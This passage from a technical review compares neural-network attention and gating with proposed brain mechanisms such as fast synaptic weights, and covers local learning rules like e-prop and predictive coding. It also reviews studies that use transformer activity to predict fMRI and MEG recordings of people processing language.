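| Rule | W afterwards | Answer to first key (should be 5) | Answer to second key (should be 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (11, 8) | 11 | 13 |
| Delta, η = 1 | (9.2, 5.6) | 9.2 | 10 |

The delta rule gets the latest item exactly right but distorts the earlier one almost as much as the additive rule does. Repeating both items many times would eventually correct both answers, but a text may state each fact only once. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) calls interference the central failure of the additive version and describes the delta rule and its successors as principled answers to it, though they reduce interference without eliminating it.

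The delta rule's improvement over the additive rule is still large in practice. Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, trained language models that combined fast weights with softmax attention over the last 64 tokens. Replacing the delta rule with the additive rule in a model of 340 million parameters lowered its average accuracy on general language tests from 47.8% to 42.2%.

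Unlike the gates of a state-space model, the delta rule can also flip the sign of a stored number. If η is 2 and the new value is 0, the stored value c becomes c + 2(0 − c) = −c. This lets a network track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s. On sequences longer than those in training, a network with the delta rule did this perfectly, while a transformer scored 2.2% on a scale where chance is 0%.

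### A proposed role for glutamate receptors

A strictly Hebbian rule multiplies the sending neuron's activity by the receiving neuron's activity. But the receiving neuron's firing is supposed to represent the output Wq, so some other physical quantity must represent the value v, and Irie and Gershman suggest calcium.

In this proposal, the fast weights are the conductances of AMPA receptors, the glutamate receptors that carry most of the fast excitatory current and so largely determine how much a neuron fires. The value is the calcium that builds up inside the receiving neuron. Calcium enters mainly through NMDA receptors, whose conductances form a second set of weights that change more slowly. A spike from a sending neuron therefore both drives the receiving neuron through the AMPA receptors and raises its calcium through the NMDA receptors. The AMPA conductance at each synapse then grows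 in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times the calcium.

Several findings fit this division of labour. Stimulating both sides of a synapse together can change AMPA receptors within seconds, whereas NMDA receptors usually change more slowly, and experimenters can induce either change without the other. The change in AMPA receptors depends on calcium, which activates enzymes that modify them. Irie and Gershman obtain the delta rule by supposing that recent activity sets a calcium threshold below which synapses weaken instead of strengthening. Models of plasticity have used such thresholds for decades. Real synaptic changes also fade, much as newer forms of linear attention shrink W slightly at every step so that old tokens lose influence.

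The mapping works only for a restricted kind of attention, because Irie and Gershman assume that queries equal keys. The score between two tokens is then the same in both directions, and tokens tend to match others that resemble them. In a transformer, the query from "cookies" can match the key of a verb such as "ate" without the query from "ate" matching the keys of nouns. The proposal also treats calcium as a weighted sum of the inputs, although calcium flow through NMDA receptors depends on voltage. A circuit would also need extra cells to represent the negative entries of W, as with other signed quantities.

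Synaptic changes may also be too slow. A change that takes seconds would lag several words behind ordinary speech. Irie and Gershman claim only that the changes are fast enough, in principle, to help with working memory tasks, and they call their account of the biology "necessarily speculative". The component processes are well documented, but nobody has shown that neurons combine them to store keys and values.

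The hippocampus may have a version in which the value comes from a separate source. Behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity changes synapses from CA3 to CA1 whether or not the CA1 cell fires. Irie and Gershman suggest that CA3 activity could serve as both key and query, while input from the entorhinal cortex supplies the value.

### Synapses that hold the score

A circuit can also compute v(k · q) by taking the dot product of the key and the query first. A synapse would then store the result, the attention score, and the value would pass through that synapse. This requires a separate comparison for every pair of key and query instead of a single shared W, but it lets the circuit apply a steep function to each score, as the softmax does.

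Ellwood (2024), in *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention*, worked out such a mechanism for pyramidal cells. Each query is a pattern of spikes in one neuron, driven by inputs near its cell body. Each key is a pattern of spikes in one axon that contacts the neuron's apical dendrites. The neuron's own spikes travel back up those dendrites, and when they coincide with spikes from an axon, NMDA receptors let calcium into the spine. The amount of calcium therefore measures how well the two patterns match. If the calcium exceeds a threshold, the synapse becomes about eight times stronger for a few seconds. The same axons then send their values, and the neuron's firing follows the values from the axon whose key matched.

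A key encoded as a pattern of spikes can be copied to many places unchanged, because a single axon delivers the same pattern to all its targets, whatever the strength of each synapse. If a bundle of axons carried the key as a list of firing rates, the synapses in each receiving area would transform that list differently, and comparisons in different areas would give different results.

Ellwood tested the mechanism in a detailed simulation of one neuron with 1,500 spines and 150 axons, each making ten synapses. One axon carried the neuron's own spike pattern and the other 149 carried random ones. Ellwood set the threshold so that in 90% of trials none of the random axons crossed it. The matching axon crossed it 45% of the time when the comparison lasted half a second, 82% of the time after one second and 98% after two. At the average rate of six spikes per second, half a second gives only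 about three spikes to compare. Shifting the spikes at random by about 2 milliseconds lowered the one-second rate from 82% to 73%.

The threshold replaces the softmax. It can select a single key very sharply, but some queries match no key and others match two. Ellwood compares a query with no match to a cue that fails to bring back a memory.

The weakest part of the proposal is the strengthening. Ellwood knows of no experimental evidence for a large, rapid increase in synaptic strength that depends on the receiving neuron's voltage. Physiologists have long observed large, short-lived increases, but these seem to arise on the sending side of the synapse, where they could not depend on a match between query and key. The mechanism also becomes less reliable as axons are added. Ellwood expects it to be difficult or impossible with thousands of independent axons unless the design changes substantially,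 so a neuron could compare its query with hundreds of keys at most. Because each axon has to transmit its key during the comparison, something else would have to replay the keys of earlier words whenever a new query arrived.

Mondal and Kumar (2025), in *Attention via Synaptic Plasticity is All You Need*, also store the score in a synapse, but their goal was an efficient image classifier. Their network uses spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. Queries and keys are lists of zeros and ones. The network counts the ones in each list, converts a higher count into an earlier spike, and uses the plasticity rule to turn the difference between the two spike times into a score.

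This score is a poor substitute for a comparison of query and key, because it depends only on the counts. For the query (1, 1, 0, 0), the identical key (1, 1, 0, 0) and the opposite key (0, 0, 1, 1) receive the same score because both contain two ones, whereas a dot product would give 2 and 0.

The network nevertheless classifies small images fairly well. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard sets of photographs with 10 and 100 categories.

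| Network (all with 9.32 million parameters) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Estimated energy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 96.73% | 81.02% | 4.25 mJ |
| Spikformer, an earlier spiking transformer | 95.19% | 77.86% | 0.79 mJ |
| Mondal and Kumar's network | 94.35% | 78.08% | 0.49 mJ |

The score does not depend on which entries are active, so the other layers probably do much of the object recognition. The energy figures come from a formula rather than measurements on a chip, and Spikformer, which does not use plasticity, had already achieved most of the saving over the ordinary transformer. Mondal and Kumar also trained the network by backpropagation. Their results show that a plasticity rule can replace the dot product in an image classifier, but they provide little evidence about whether synapses can retrieve stored items.

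### Fast weights without changing synapses

A network can also keep W in the activity of its neurons while its synapses stay fixed. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi et al., 2023) proves that a gated recurrent network can reproduce linear attention exactly. Gates on the input multiply each entry of the key by each entry of the value. One group of neurons accumulates these products without decay, while another holds only the current query. Gates on the output then multiply the accumulated products by the query, and a final layer sums the results.

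Training can find this solution. Zucchet and colleagues trained a network with 100 recurrent neurons to imitate a linear attention layer with four-entry inputs. They could then remove 86 of the neurons without changing what the network computed. The remaining 14 match the number in the most compact version of their construction, which uses ten for the products and four for the query. When they replaced the gates with an additive hidden layer that had the same number of weights, the network imitated attention much less well.

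They also trained networks on a task that was not defined in terms of attention. The network received 12 examples of a linear relationship and had to predict the output for a new input. The best possible linear attention layer has an error of 0.0947 on this task. The gated network reached 0.0945, and an analysis of its calculations showed that it used the same method as the attention layer.

These were small networks with simplified gates, and not every gated network behaves this way. A single LSTM layer could in theory implement linear attention, but training did not produce that solution. The construction also requires many more weights than attention does. For lists of length d, a linear attention layer has 3d² weights, while the number in the recurrent network grows as d⁴. With 128 entries, that is about 49,000 weights compared with hundreds of millions. Zucchet and colleagues found that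 networks can use a smaller version when the attention they imitate has a simple structure, but they leave open whether attention in practical models is simple enough.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that circuits with long memories, such as those in the prefrontal cortex, might hold associations in this way. Such a circuit would not need very fast plasticity, but its neurons would again have to multiply pairs of signals and hold graded values almost perfectly. With 128 entries, the straightforward version needs about 16,500 neurons to store what 256 neurons could store in the synapses between them.

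An experiment could help tell the two kinds of memory apart. If an animal holds new associations in its synapses, briefly silencing the neurons should leave the associations intact, and blocking rapid changes in AMPA receptors should prevent them from forming. If the associations exist only as activity, silencing the neurons should erase them.

### The cost in retrieval

Irie and colleagues compared softmax attention with the delta rule, the form of attention that is easiest to map onto synapses, in language models trained on the same 15 billion tokens. Softmax attention did better on the retrieval tests, in which the models mostly had to find particular facts in a document.

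| Parameters | Average accuracy on | Softmax attention | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | General language tests | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| 340 million | Retrieval tests | 44.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.3 billion | General language tests | 53.0% | 52.3% |
| 1.3 billion | Retrieval tests | 53.3% | 28.8% |

Linear and softmax attention perform almost equally on general tests, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, compared four kinds of linear attention with softmax attention in models of about 340 million parameters. The gap was largest when a rare token reappeared at least 512 tokens later, after the same preceding token as before. There, the linear models typically gave the correct token about 43–59% of the probability that the softmax model gave it. The gap was much smaller when the rare token reappeared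 after a different token. Softmax attention is thus especially good at using an exact cue to find something far back in the text.

The limited capacity of a fixed-size memory does not fully explain the gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers on artificial lists of paired items and found that the number of pairs a layer could recall grew in proportion to the size of W, at about one pair for every 32 to 36 stored numbers. Accuracy declined gradually as they added pairs, as expected from interference. A layer the size of those in their language models, with about 130,000 stored numbers, recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs with the delta rule and 3,018 with the additive rule.

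Ordinary training seems to leave much of this capacity unused. In the text that Lindqvist and Orvieto examined, only 1.7% of tokens were repeats that a model could predict by looking back for a rare pair. When they repeated sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context, the linear models improved. Doing both in the last fifth of training closed the gap with a softmax model on distant repeats, but made general language modelling slightly worse. The softmax model had not received this extra training, so the result does not show that the two kinds of attention are equally good at retrieval.

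Since 130,000 synapses is a small number for a brain, capacity is a less serious obstacle than precision. The layers in these experiments store numbers accurately and update them instantly. In a brain, noise in synaptic strengths would add to the interference between memories, and slow changes would delay each new memory.

Engineers deal with the retrieval gap by combining softmax and linear attention. *Delta-Matching* (2026) reports that about 8% of the layers in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H use softmax attention, while Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next use one softmax layer for every three linear ones. Irie and colleagues put both kinds in every layer and varied how many recent tokens the softmax part covered. A short window was not enough for the smaller model, which averaged 19.8% on the retrieval tests with 64 tokens and 40.4% with 1,024.

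Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, examined how linear and softmax layers work together in Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0. They gave each model a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the answer first appeared at one softmax layer, and the linear layers just before it determined which pair that layer looked up. When they took the output of those linear layers from a prompt about one word and inserted it into a prompt about another, the model answered the question about the first word in 97–99% of cases, even though the list and question in the second prompt had not changed.

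The linear layers thus build the query, and the softmax layer uses it to search a separate record of every token. Fast synapses could plausibly build the query, but the search requires a store that grows with each token and a sharp selection from it, which are the hardest parts to find in a brain.

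## Learning when signals are multiplied

The gates and attention heads described so far depend on learned weights, and nearly all of their networks learned these weights by backpropagation. A brain that multiplied signals would also need a way to learn which signals to multiply.

### Backpropagation and its biological problems

Training a network requires determining how much each weight contributed to an error. This credit assignment problem is easy for a single layer. Yang and Wang show that each weight should change in proportion to the error of the output unit times the activity of the input unit. Both quantities could be present at a synapse.

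With more layers, the hidden units have no targets. Suppose an input of 2 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a hidden unit, whose output passes through a weight of 3 to the output unit. Without nonlinear functions, the hidden unit's activity is 1 and the output is 3. If the target is 5, the output error is 2, so the second weight should change in proportion to the output error times the hidden unit's activity, 2 × 1 = 2. Backpropagation finds the hidden unit's error by multiplying the output error by the second weight, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. The first weight should then change in proportion to this error times the input, 6 × 2 = 12.

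The change at the first synapse thus depends on the strength of the second. Axons carry spikes in one direction, so a brain would need a separate feedback connection that always had the same strength as the forward one. This is the weight transport problem. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, consider it a smaller problem than getting accurate error information back to each neuron, since a neuron's activity affects every neuron after it. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* adds that backpropagation needs two separate phases, and the network has to store its activity from the first to use in the second.

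The feedback weights don't have to be exact. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that fixed random feedback weights are enough for effective learning, as Millidge and colleagues recount. In the example, a feedback weight of 1 instead of 3 would change the first weight by 4 instead of 12, still in the right direction.

### The gradient of a product

If a unit computes y = g·v, a small change in g changes y by v times that amount, and a small change in v changes y by g times that amount. The error for each factor is therefore the output error multiplied by the other factor. In the table, the output error is always 1.

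| Gate g | Content v | Error for g | Error for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −5 | −5 | 0.1 |

If the unit added its inputs instead, both errors would be 1 in every row.

A closed gate blocks learning in the branch that supplies the content. This is correct in the short run, because that branch had no effect on the output. But the network can get stuck, because the content cannot improve until the gate opens, and training does little to open the gate until the content is useful. The gate can still learn, but a sigmoid gate learns slowly when it is nearly closed, because the sigmoid's slope is g(1 − g). If the content v is 5, the error that reaches the gate's weighted sum is 0.45 when g is 0.1 and only 0.05 when g is 0.01.

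Products make the feedback problem harder. A feedback connection could slowly learn to match a fixed weight, but the gate g and the content v change with every input, so the feedback path would need a multiplicative gate of its own. Replacing g with a fixed positive weight in the feedback path would keep the sign right, but it would also change the content's weights when the gate was closed. Replacing v in the same way would make the sign wrong whenever v was negative, though this matters less in a brain, where firing rates cannot be negative.

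The location of the learning synapses also matters. If g and v meet in one cell, the synapses on that cell might be able to detect both. But if other cells compute g and v from their own inputs, the value of g has to travel back to the cells that computed v, and the value of v to the cells that computed g.

### The LSTM and its subtractive version

Costa and colleagues compared how errors reach the weights that produce new content in an LSTM and in their subtractive version, the subLSTM. For a single time step, and ignoring the recurrent connections, the weights change in proportion to the input times the following factors:

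LSTM: Δ ⊙ o ⊙ tanh′(c) ⊙ i ⊙ tanh′(a)

subLSTM: Δ ⊙ σ′(c) ⊙ σ′(a)

Δ is the error from the layer above, a is the weighted sum that produces the content, and the prime symbol (′) marks the slope of a function. The gates o and i do not appear in the second formula because subtracting a gate's value from a signal does not affect how much the result changes when the signal changes.

Costa and colleagues present this as an advantage, but its size depends on the gates. If a and c are 0, the slope of tanh is 1 and that of the sigmoid is 0.25. With Δ at 1, the factors multiply to:

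| Input and output gates | LSTM | subLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Both 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Both 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| Either 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The LSTM's error signal is stronger when its gates are fairly open, and the subLSTM's is stronger when its gates are nearly shut. Small changes in the input signal always get past a subtractive gate, which makes it an imperfect gate but also lets errors pass back through it.

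The more important benefit for biology is that the gates become easier to train. In an LSTM, the error for the input gate is multiplied by the new content, and the error for the output gate by the stored memory. In the subLSTM, both factors disappear and only the sign changes, so an inhibitory neuron acting as a gate could learn when to open without information about the signal it controls. The main version still has a multiplicative forget gate, but another version uses a constant decay rate instead. Even that version needs errors to travel back through the other weights and through time, and its performance fell behind the LSTM's as the networks grew.

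### Learning rules for attention

Granier and Senn derived formulas for how the weights in their cortico-thalamic circuit should change to bring its output closer to a target. The target could be the next word for language, or what the centre of the eye sees after its next movement for vision. They checked the formulas against numerical estimates, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the brain learns this way.

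The full learning rules need information from the whole cortical area. Raising one attention score also raises the total that divides every score, so the rules for queries and keys depend on how each token's contribution compares with the others'. A transformer also uses the same matrices for every token, so the rules add up changes over all pairs of tokens.

Granier and Senn make two simplifications. They leave out the division by the total, and they give each microcolumn its own weights. For positive queries and keys, the rules for one microcolumn can then be as simple as:

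change in value weights ∝ (k · q) × b × input

change in query weights ∝ (v · b) × k × input

change in key weights ∝ (v · b) × q × input

Here b is the output error sent back through the output weights. In the earlier example, the query is (3, 1), the key is (1, 2), the value is (2, 4) and the score is 5. If b is (1, 0), then v · b is 2. The query entries change in proportion to (2, 4), the key entries to (6, 2) and the value entries to (5, 0), each multiplied by the activity of the sending neuron.

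As with any product, learning in the query's and key's synapses each depends on the other's signal. The circuit helps here because both signals arrive at the same upper-layer cell. The factor v · b is harder to supply because it combines the values and errors of many layer 5 cells and must reach every upper-layer cell in the microcolumn. Computing b also requires passing the error back through the output weights, so the weight transport problem remains.

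The simplified rules ignore divisive normalisation, which is one of the better-supported parts of the circuit. Separate weights also mean that each of the 1,089 microcolumns in a circuit for 33 tokens learns only from its own pair of positions. If one learns how the third word relates to the fourth, another has to learn the same thing about the fourth and the fifth. Granier and Senn suggest that separate compartments in the dendrites could calculate the necessary factors, but they leave the detailed mechanism "pending" and have not tested how well a network with these rules would perform.

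### Traces that wait for an error

In a recurrent network, an error may arrive long after the activity that caused it. Backpropagation through time handles this by storing all the activity and working backwards through it. Real-time recurrent learning instead works forwards, tracking how each weight has affected each unit. It would have to update 2.2 billion values at every step for an LSTM layer with 650 memory cells and 3.4 million weights.

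Guillaume Bellec and colleagues introduced an approximation called e-prop for recurrent networks of spiking neurons. Each synapse keeps an eligibility trace, which *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026) defines as the derivative of the receiving neuron's output with respect to the synapse's weight. When an error signal arrives, the synapse multiplies it by the trace. The method saves computation by ignoring some of a weight's effects. According to *A Scalable Hybrid Training Approach for Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), the trace includes effects within the receiving neuron but not those that pass through other neurons in the same layer.

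These spiking neurons add their inputs, but the same idea can be applied to an LSTM's memory cell. For a weight that produces new content, the trace is:

new trace = f × old trace + i × tanh′(a) × input

The gates that protect the memory therefore protect the trace too. If the forget gate f stays at 1 after the cell stores something, the trace is intact when the error arrives, and if f is slightly below 1, the trace fades at the same rate as the memory. The rule uses only the gates of the synapse's own cell, which makes it much more local than backpropagation. But in an LSTM, each cell's output also helps set the other cells' gates at the next step. The trace leaves out that effect, so a cell gets no direct credit for opening another cell's gate at the right time.

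State-space models such as Mamba avoid this problem within a layer, because their gates do not depend on the layer's previous output. Irie and Gershman note that this makes exact real-time recurrent learning practical. Removing the dependence on previous output would therefore make gates easier to train as well as easier to build in a brain.

Learning is harder in stacked layers because errors have to reach the lower ones. Millidge (2025), in *Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks*, notes that earlier work on these methods dealt with a single recurrent layer, and derives traces for deeper networks. E-prop also needs a separate error signal for each neuron, so a single chemical signal broadcast to all of them, such as dopamine, would not be enough.

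*Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) reproduces Bellec's tasks with a version of e-prop suited to large spiking networks with few connections per neuron. These networks have neither LSTM gates nor attention, so their success provides little evidence about learning through multiplied signals.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the cortex, in which each area predicts the activity of the area below and only the prediction errors travel onwards. *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026) describes its more recent use as a training method, in which each weight change depends only on errors in the same layer and the one next to it.

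In the three-unit example, training holds the output at its target of 5 and lets the hidden activity shift until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. The hidden activity rises from the predicted 1 to 1.6, which leaves an error of 0.6 there and an error of 5 − 3 × 1.6 = 0.2 at the output. These errors are in the same proportion as backpropagation's 6 and 2, but a tenth of the size. They become 6 and 2 if the network keeps its original predictions while the errors settle, but then it has to store those predictions.

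Millidge and colleagues extended the method to any network built from differentiable steps, including LSTMs, and described the resulting learning rules as local and mostly Hebbian. Errors pass only between neighbouring units, but they are still multiplied by the slope of each step. An error that returns through a gate is therefore multiplied by the gate's value, so the feedback problem for products remains.

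Millidge and colleagues trained an LSTM without backpropagation to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare. Over five runs, its accuracy was indistinguishable from that of an LSTM trained by backpropagation, but it required about 200 times as much computation, according to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021). A brain might avoid some of this overhead because all its units can settle at once. A more serious difficulty is that the method made a separate copy of the network for each of 100 time steps and let errors settle across all of them, so a brain would have to keep 100 successive moments of activity available together.

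Attention was harder to train with predictive coding. Pinchetti, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Coding beyond Gaussian Distributions*, trained a transformer with one block and one attention head on 200,000 sentences of up to 32 tokens. Perplexity (lower is better) was 162.6 with backpropagation and 590.1 with standard predictive coding. They attribute the gap to the softmax, because standard predictive coding treats the errors of different units as independent, while softmax weights depend on one another. When they measured the error in the softmax layers as a difference between two probability distributions, perplexity fell to 175.9, about 8% above backpropagation.

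Normalisation is also the step that Granier and Senn had to leave out. The LSTM's memory uses many multiplications but no normalisation, and predictive coding trained the network without loss of accuracy. For predictive coding at least, dividing by a shared total seems to be a bigger obstacle than multiplying two signals.

Later work has focused on training deeper networks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) achieved stable training in fully connected networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple classification tasks, and says it is unknown whether standard transformers can be trained this way. That seems too pessimistic for a single transformer block, given Pinchetti and colleagues' result with a modified version of the method. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that the best number of settling steps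 was always at least the number of layers. If this held for a network with GPT-3's 96 layers and each step took 10 milliseconds, each input would take about a second or more.

Predictive coding does not always follow backpropagation closely. In *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), the alignment between the two methods' weight changes stayed below 0.7 for every variant, where 1 would mean the same direction. One variant, which changed the order in which hidden activities settle, trained better without simply reproducing backpropagation's changes, so a brain may not need exact gradients either.

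### Other ways to train transformers locally

Some methods are local only in a loose sense. *LocalProp* (2026) divides a transformer into modules, such as single blocks, and gives each its own error signal. Errors don't pass between modules, which saves memory, but backpropagation still trains the weights inside each one. The method avoids long-distance feedback, but it doesn't solve the problem of learning through products, because every attention head and feed-forward gate lies within a block.

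*An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) describes a transformer circuit in which each adjustable component's update meets a locality criterion. In-context learning means learning a new task from examples in the input. The circuit replaces the dot product of query and key with something close to an older form of attention, which adds the two and applies a nonlinear function. The paper therefore offers some evidence that attention can be trained locally, but not that dot-product attention can.

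Another approach is to search for learning rules automatically. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) starts from the observation that many classical rules are simple polynomials in the synapse's weight and the activity on either side of it. The method lists the possible terms and learns a coefficient for each. The rule for a gate's content branch multiplies the error, the gate's value and the input, so it also has this form if the gate's value is available at the synapse. So far the method has worked on minimal problems in classification, reconstruction and self-supervised learning.

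In their survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) conclude that the ways networks compute have diversified much more than the ways they learn, and that the largest systems still depend on backpropagation or its close relatives. They also point out that current chips are better suited to large, regular matrix operations than to scattered local updates. Hardware is therefore part of the reason that no large transformer has been trained by local rules.

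### Evolution as the trainer

Irie and Gershman suggest that backpropagation may not need a counterpart in an animal's lifetime. They interpret training the slow weights as evolution, and changing the fast weights by a local rule as learning during life. Researchers have trained slow weights with evolution-like search instead of backpropagation.

Slow weights can encode a learning method. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, in which linear attention receives examples with their correct answers. The key is the example's input, and the value is the error of an initial guess. Adding their product to the fast weights is one step of gradient descent. Suppose the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the initial guess is always 0. The errors times the inputs add up to 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, the fast weight becomes 2, and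 the network correctly answers 6 for a new input of 3. This update doesn't send errors back through any layer, but it needs the correct answers as input. In language, the correct answer is the next word, which arrives as the text continues.

This reading works only if the genome can specify the slow weights. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can carry 2 bits, so it can hold about 6.2 billion bits. GPT-3's 174.6 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 2.8 trillion bits, or about 450 times as much. Even at one bit each they would fill 28 genomes, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Evolution also receives far less guidance than backpropagation, because survival and reproduction do not indicate which synapse was at fault. The contents differ too, since a language model's slow weights hold vocabulary and facts that people learn after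 birth.

A learning rule takes much less information to specify. A linear attention head with 128 entries has 49,152 slow weights, which at 16 bits each would fill about 0.013% of the genome. Von Oswald's construction needs even less, because its matrices consist mostly of zeros and regular diagonals, which development could produce with a rule such as "connect each neuron to its counterpart". The genome would also have to specify which cells carry keys and values, where those cells form synapses and which receptors they use. The fly's T4 cell shows that development can arrange a multiplying circuit in this much detail.

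Comparing training to evolution is therefore plausible for compact, regular circuits that learn, but not for most of what a language model knows. The comparison also leaves out long-term learning within a lifetime. In current models, fast weights normally start afresh with each text, whereas people remember a language for decades. Such learning requires lasting changes to synapses, and if the circuits contain gates, it has to assign credit through them.

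Learning would be easier if the gates were inborn, because the animal would have to learn only the content. The synapses that carry the content should still change only when the gate is open, but a cell might do this without an extra signal. The calcium that triggers many synaptic changes enters through NMDA receptors only when the membrane voltage is high enough, so inhibition that closes a gate on a cell would also tend to stop the cell's excitatory synapses from changing.

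## Whether models with gates and attention predict brain activity

Neuroscientists can compare a network's activity with brain recordings from people who read or hear the same text, however the network learned its weights. Transformers predict these recordings at least as well as simpler models do, which one might not expect if gates and attention had made artificial networks less like the brain. Researchers disagree about why transformers predict the recordings this well.

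### Fitting and scoring an encoding model

An encoding model is a statistical model that predicts recorded brain activity from the internal activity of an artificial network. Many of the recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Blood oxygen follows neural activity with a delay of several seconds. Researchers run the same text through the network and, for each voxel, find weights that turn the network's activity into the voxel's response:

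predicted response = b₀ + Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ

The h's are the outputs of one layer of the network, and the b's are the fitted weights. A layer of GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model that many of these studies use, has 1,600 outputs. An experiment may include only a few hundred sentences, so many different sets of weights would fit the data perfectly but predict responses to new sentences poorly. Most studies therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They fit the weights to part of the data and test them on the rest. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded responses.

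An encoding model is a weighted sum, so it cannot multiply the network's signals. Suppose two units independently take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and a voxel's activity is proportional to their product. No weighted sum of the two units correlates with the voxel, but the encoding model can predict it perfectly if a third unit in the network computes the product. A network that multiplies the right signals therefore has an advantage in principle.

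Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the same sentence produces a slightly different recording each time. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation a model could reach. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) estimates it from a story that each person heard ten times. If the average responses to two halves of the repetitions correlate at r, the reliability of all ten together is 2r/(1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of that. If r is 0.25, the reliability is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.63, so a model with a correlation of 0.32 would reach about half the ceiling.

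### Early evidence for a match

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared how well 43 language models predict three sets of brain recordings. Ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, five read single sentences with electrodes on the surface of their brains, and five listened to stories in a scanner. The comparison covered only parts of the brain that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

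GPT2-XL did best overall. It came close to 100% of the noise ceiling for the passages and the single sentences, and reached 32% for the stories. The raw correlations were low, because the ceilings were only 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A score of 100% on the passages therefore corresponds to about 10% of the variance in the recordings.

Transformers predicted brain activity better than recurrent networks, though the comparison included only two recurrent networks. Both did better than static word embeddings such as GloVe, which give a word the same list of numbers in every context. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44.

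An untrained GPT2-XL with random weights averaged about 51% of the ceiling, whereas random word embeddings of the same size stayed below 15%. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the transformer's design contributes to the match with brain activity, apart from anything the model learns.

In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) analysed recordings from 102 people who read 400 separate Dutch sentences, once in an fMRI scanner and once with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of neural activity from outside the head. A middle layer of a transformer had an average correlation of 0.048 with the fMRI responses and 0.041 with the MEG responses.

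The noise ceilings were 0.060 for fMRI and 0.020 for MEG, so the transformer's MEG score was twice the supposed maximum. Caucheteux and King estimated the ceilings by predicting each person's responses from everyone else's. Other people's recordings are noisy too, which probably made the estimate too low. A score near 100% of a noise ceiling therefore does not prove that a model has captured everything predictable in the responses.

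The middle layer did better than the same transformer's word embeddings, which ignore context, with correlations 0.010 to 0.016 higher in several areas involved in language. Next, 36 transformers were trained on the same Wikipedia text and tested at many stages of training. Accuracy at predicting words mattered more to the match with the brain than any other property examined, but the match eventually stopped improving. Transformers that predict the next word fitted the fMRI data best when they were right 32% of the time, although the most accurate reached 46%. Random networks again scored above chance, at about 0.02 for both kinds of recording.

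### Predicting brain activity from attention heads

Both studies used the overall activity of a layer, which mixes the results of attention with everything else the network has computed. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) examined the attention heads separately in BERT, a transformer that processes each word using the words on both sides of it. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head outputs 64 numbers for each token. These outputs contain all the information that a word receives from other words.

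The fMRI recordings came from 63 people who each listened to about 13 minutes of stories. The outputs of the attention heads predicted the recorded responses about as well as the layers' overall activity did, and better than grammatical labels, such as parts of speech, in most of the language areas tested. The heads' outputs had almost no correlation with the layers' overall activity (−0.004), so the two predicted the responses about equally well but in different ways.

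Kumar and colleagues also compared how heavily the encoding model weighted each head in different language areas. Two patterns accounted for 92% of the variation across areas. One of them had a correlation of 0.65 with how far back in the text a head usually attends. Areas at the front of the brain and the front of the left temporal lobe relied more on heads that attend further back. When the researchers shuffled the numbers among the heads of each layer, the top two patterns accounted for only 17% of the variation, and the highest correlation with distance fell to 0.26.

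The way trained heads divide up the context is therefore related in some way to how language areas divide it. A recurrent network in which some units forget quickly and others slowly would also separate recent context from distant context, so the relation does not mean that the areas compare queries with keys. Kumar and colleagues write that the heads' outputs are "not positioned to serve as mechanistic models" of language processing in the cortex.

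Other researchers also compare attention with behaviour. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* cites 2025 work by Gao and colleagues that used both behavioural and neural measures. According to *Through the Looking Glass*, how well attention weights match where people look while reading depends on the architecture and the layer. The paper also notes that eye movements depend on visual acuity and muscle control, which have no counterpart in a transformer.

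### Products of visual features

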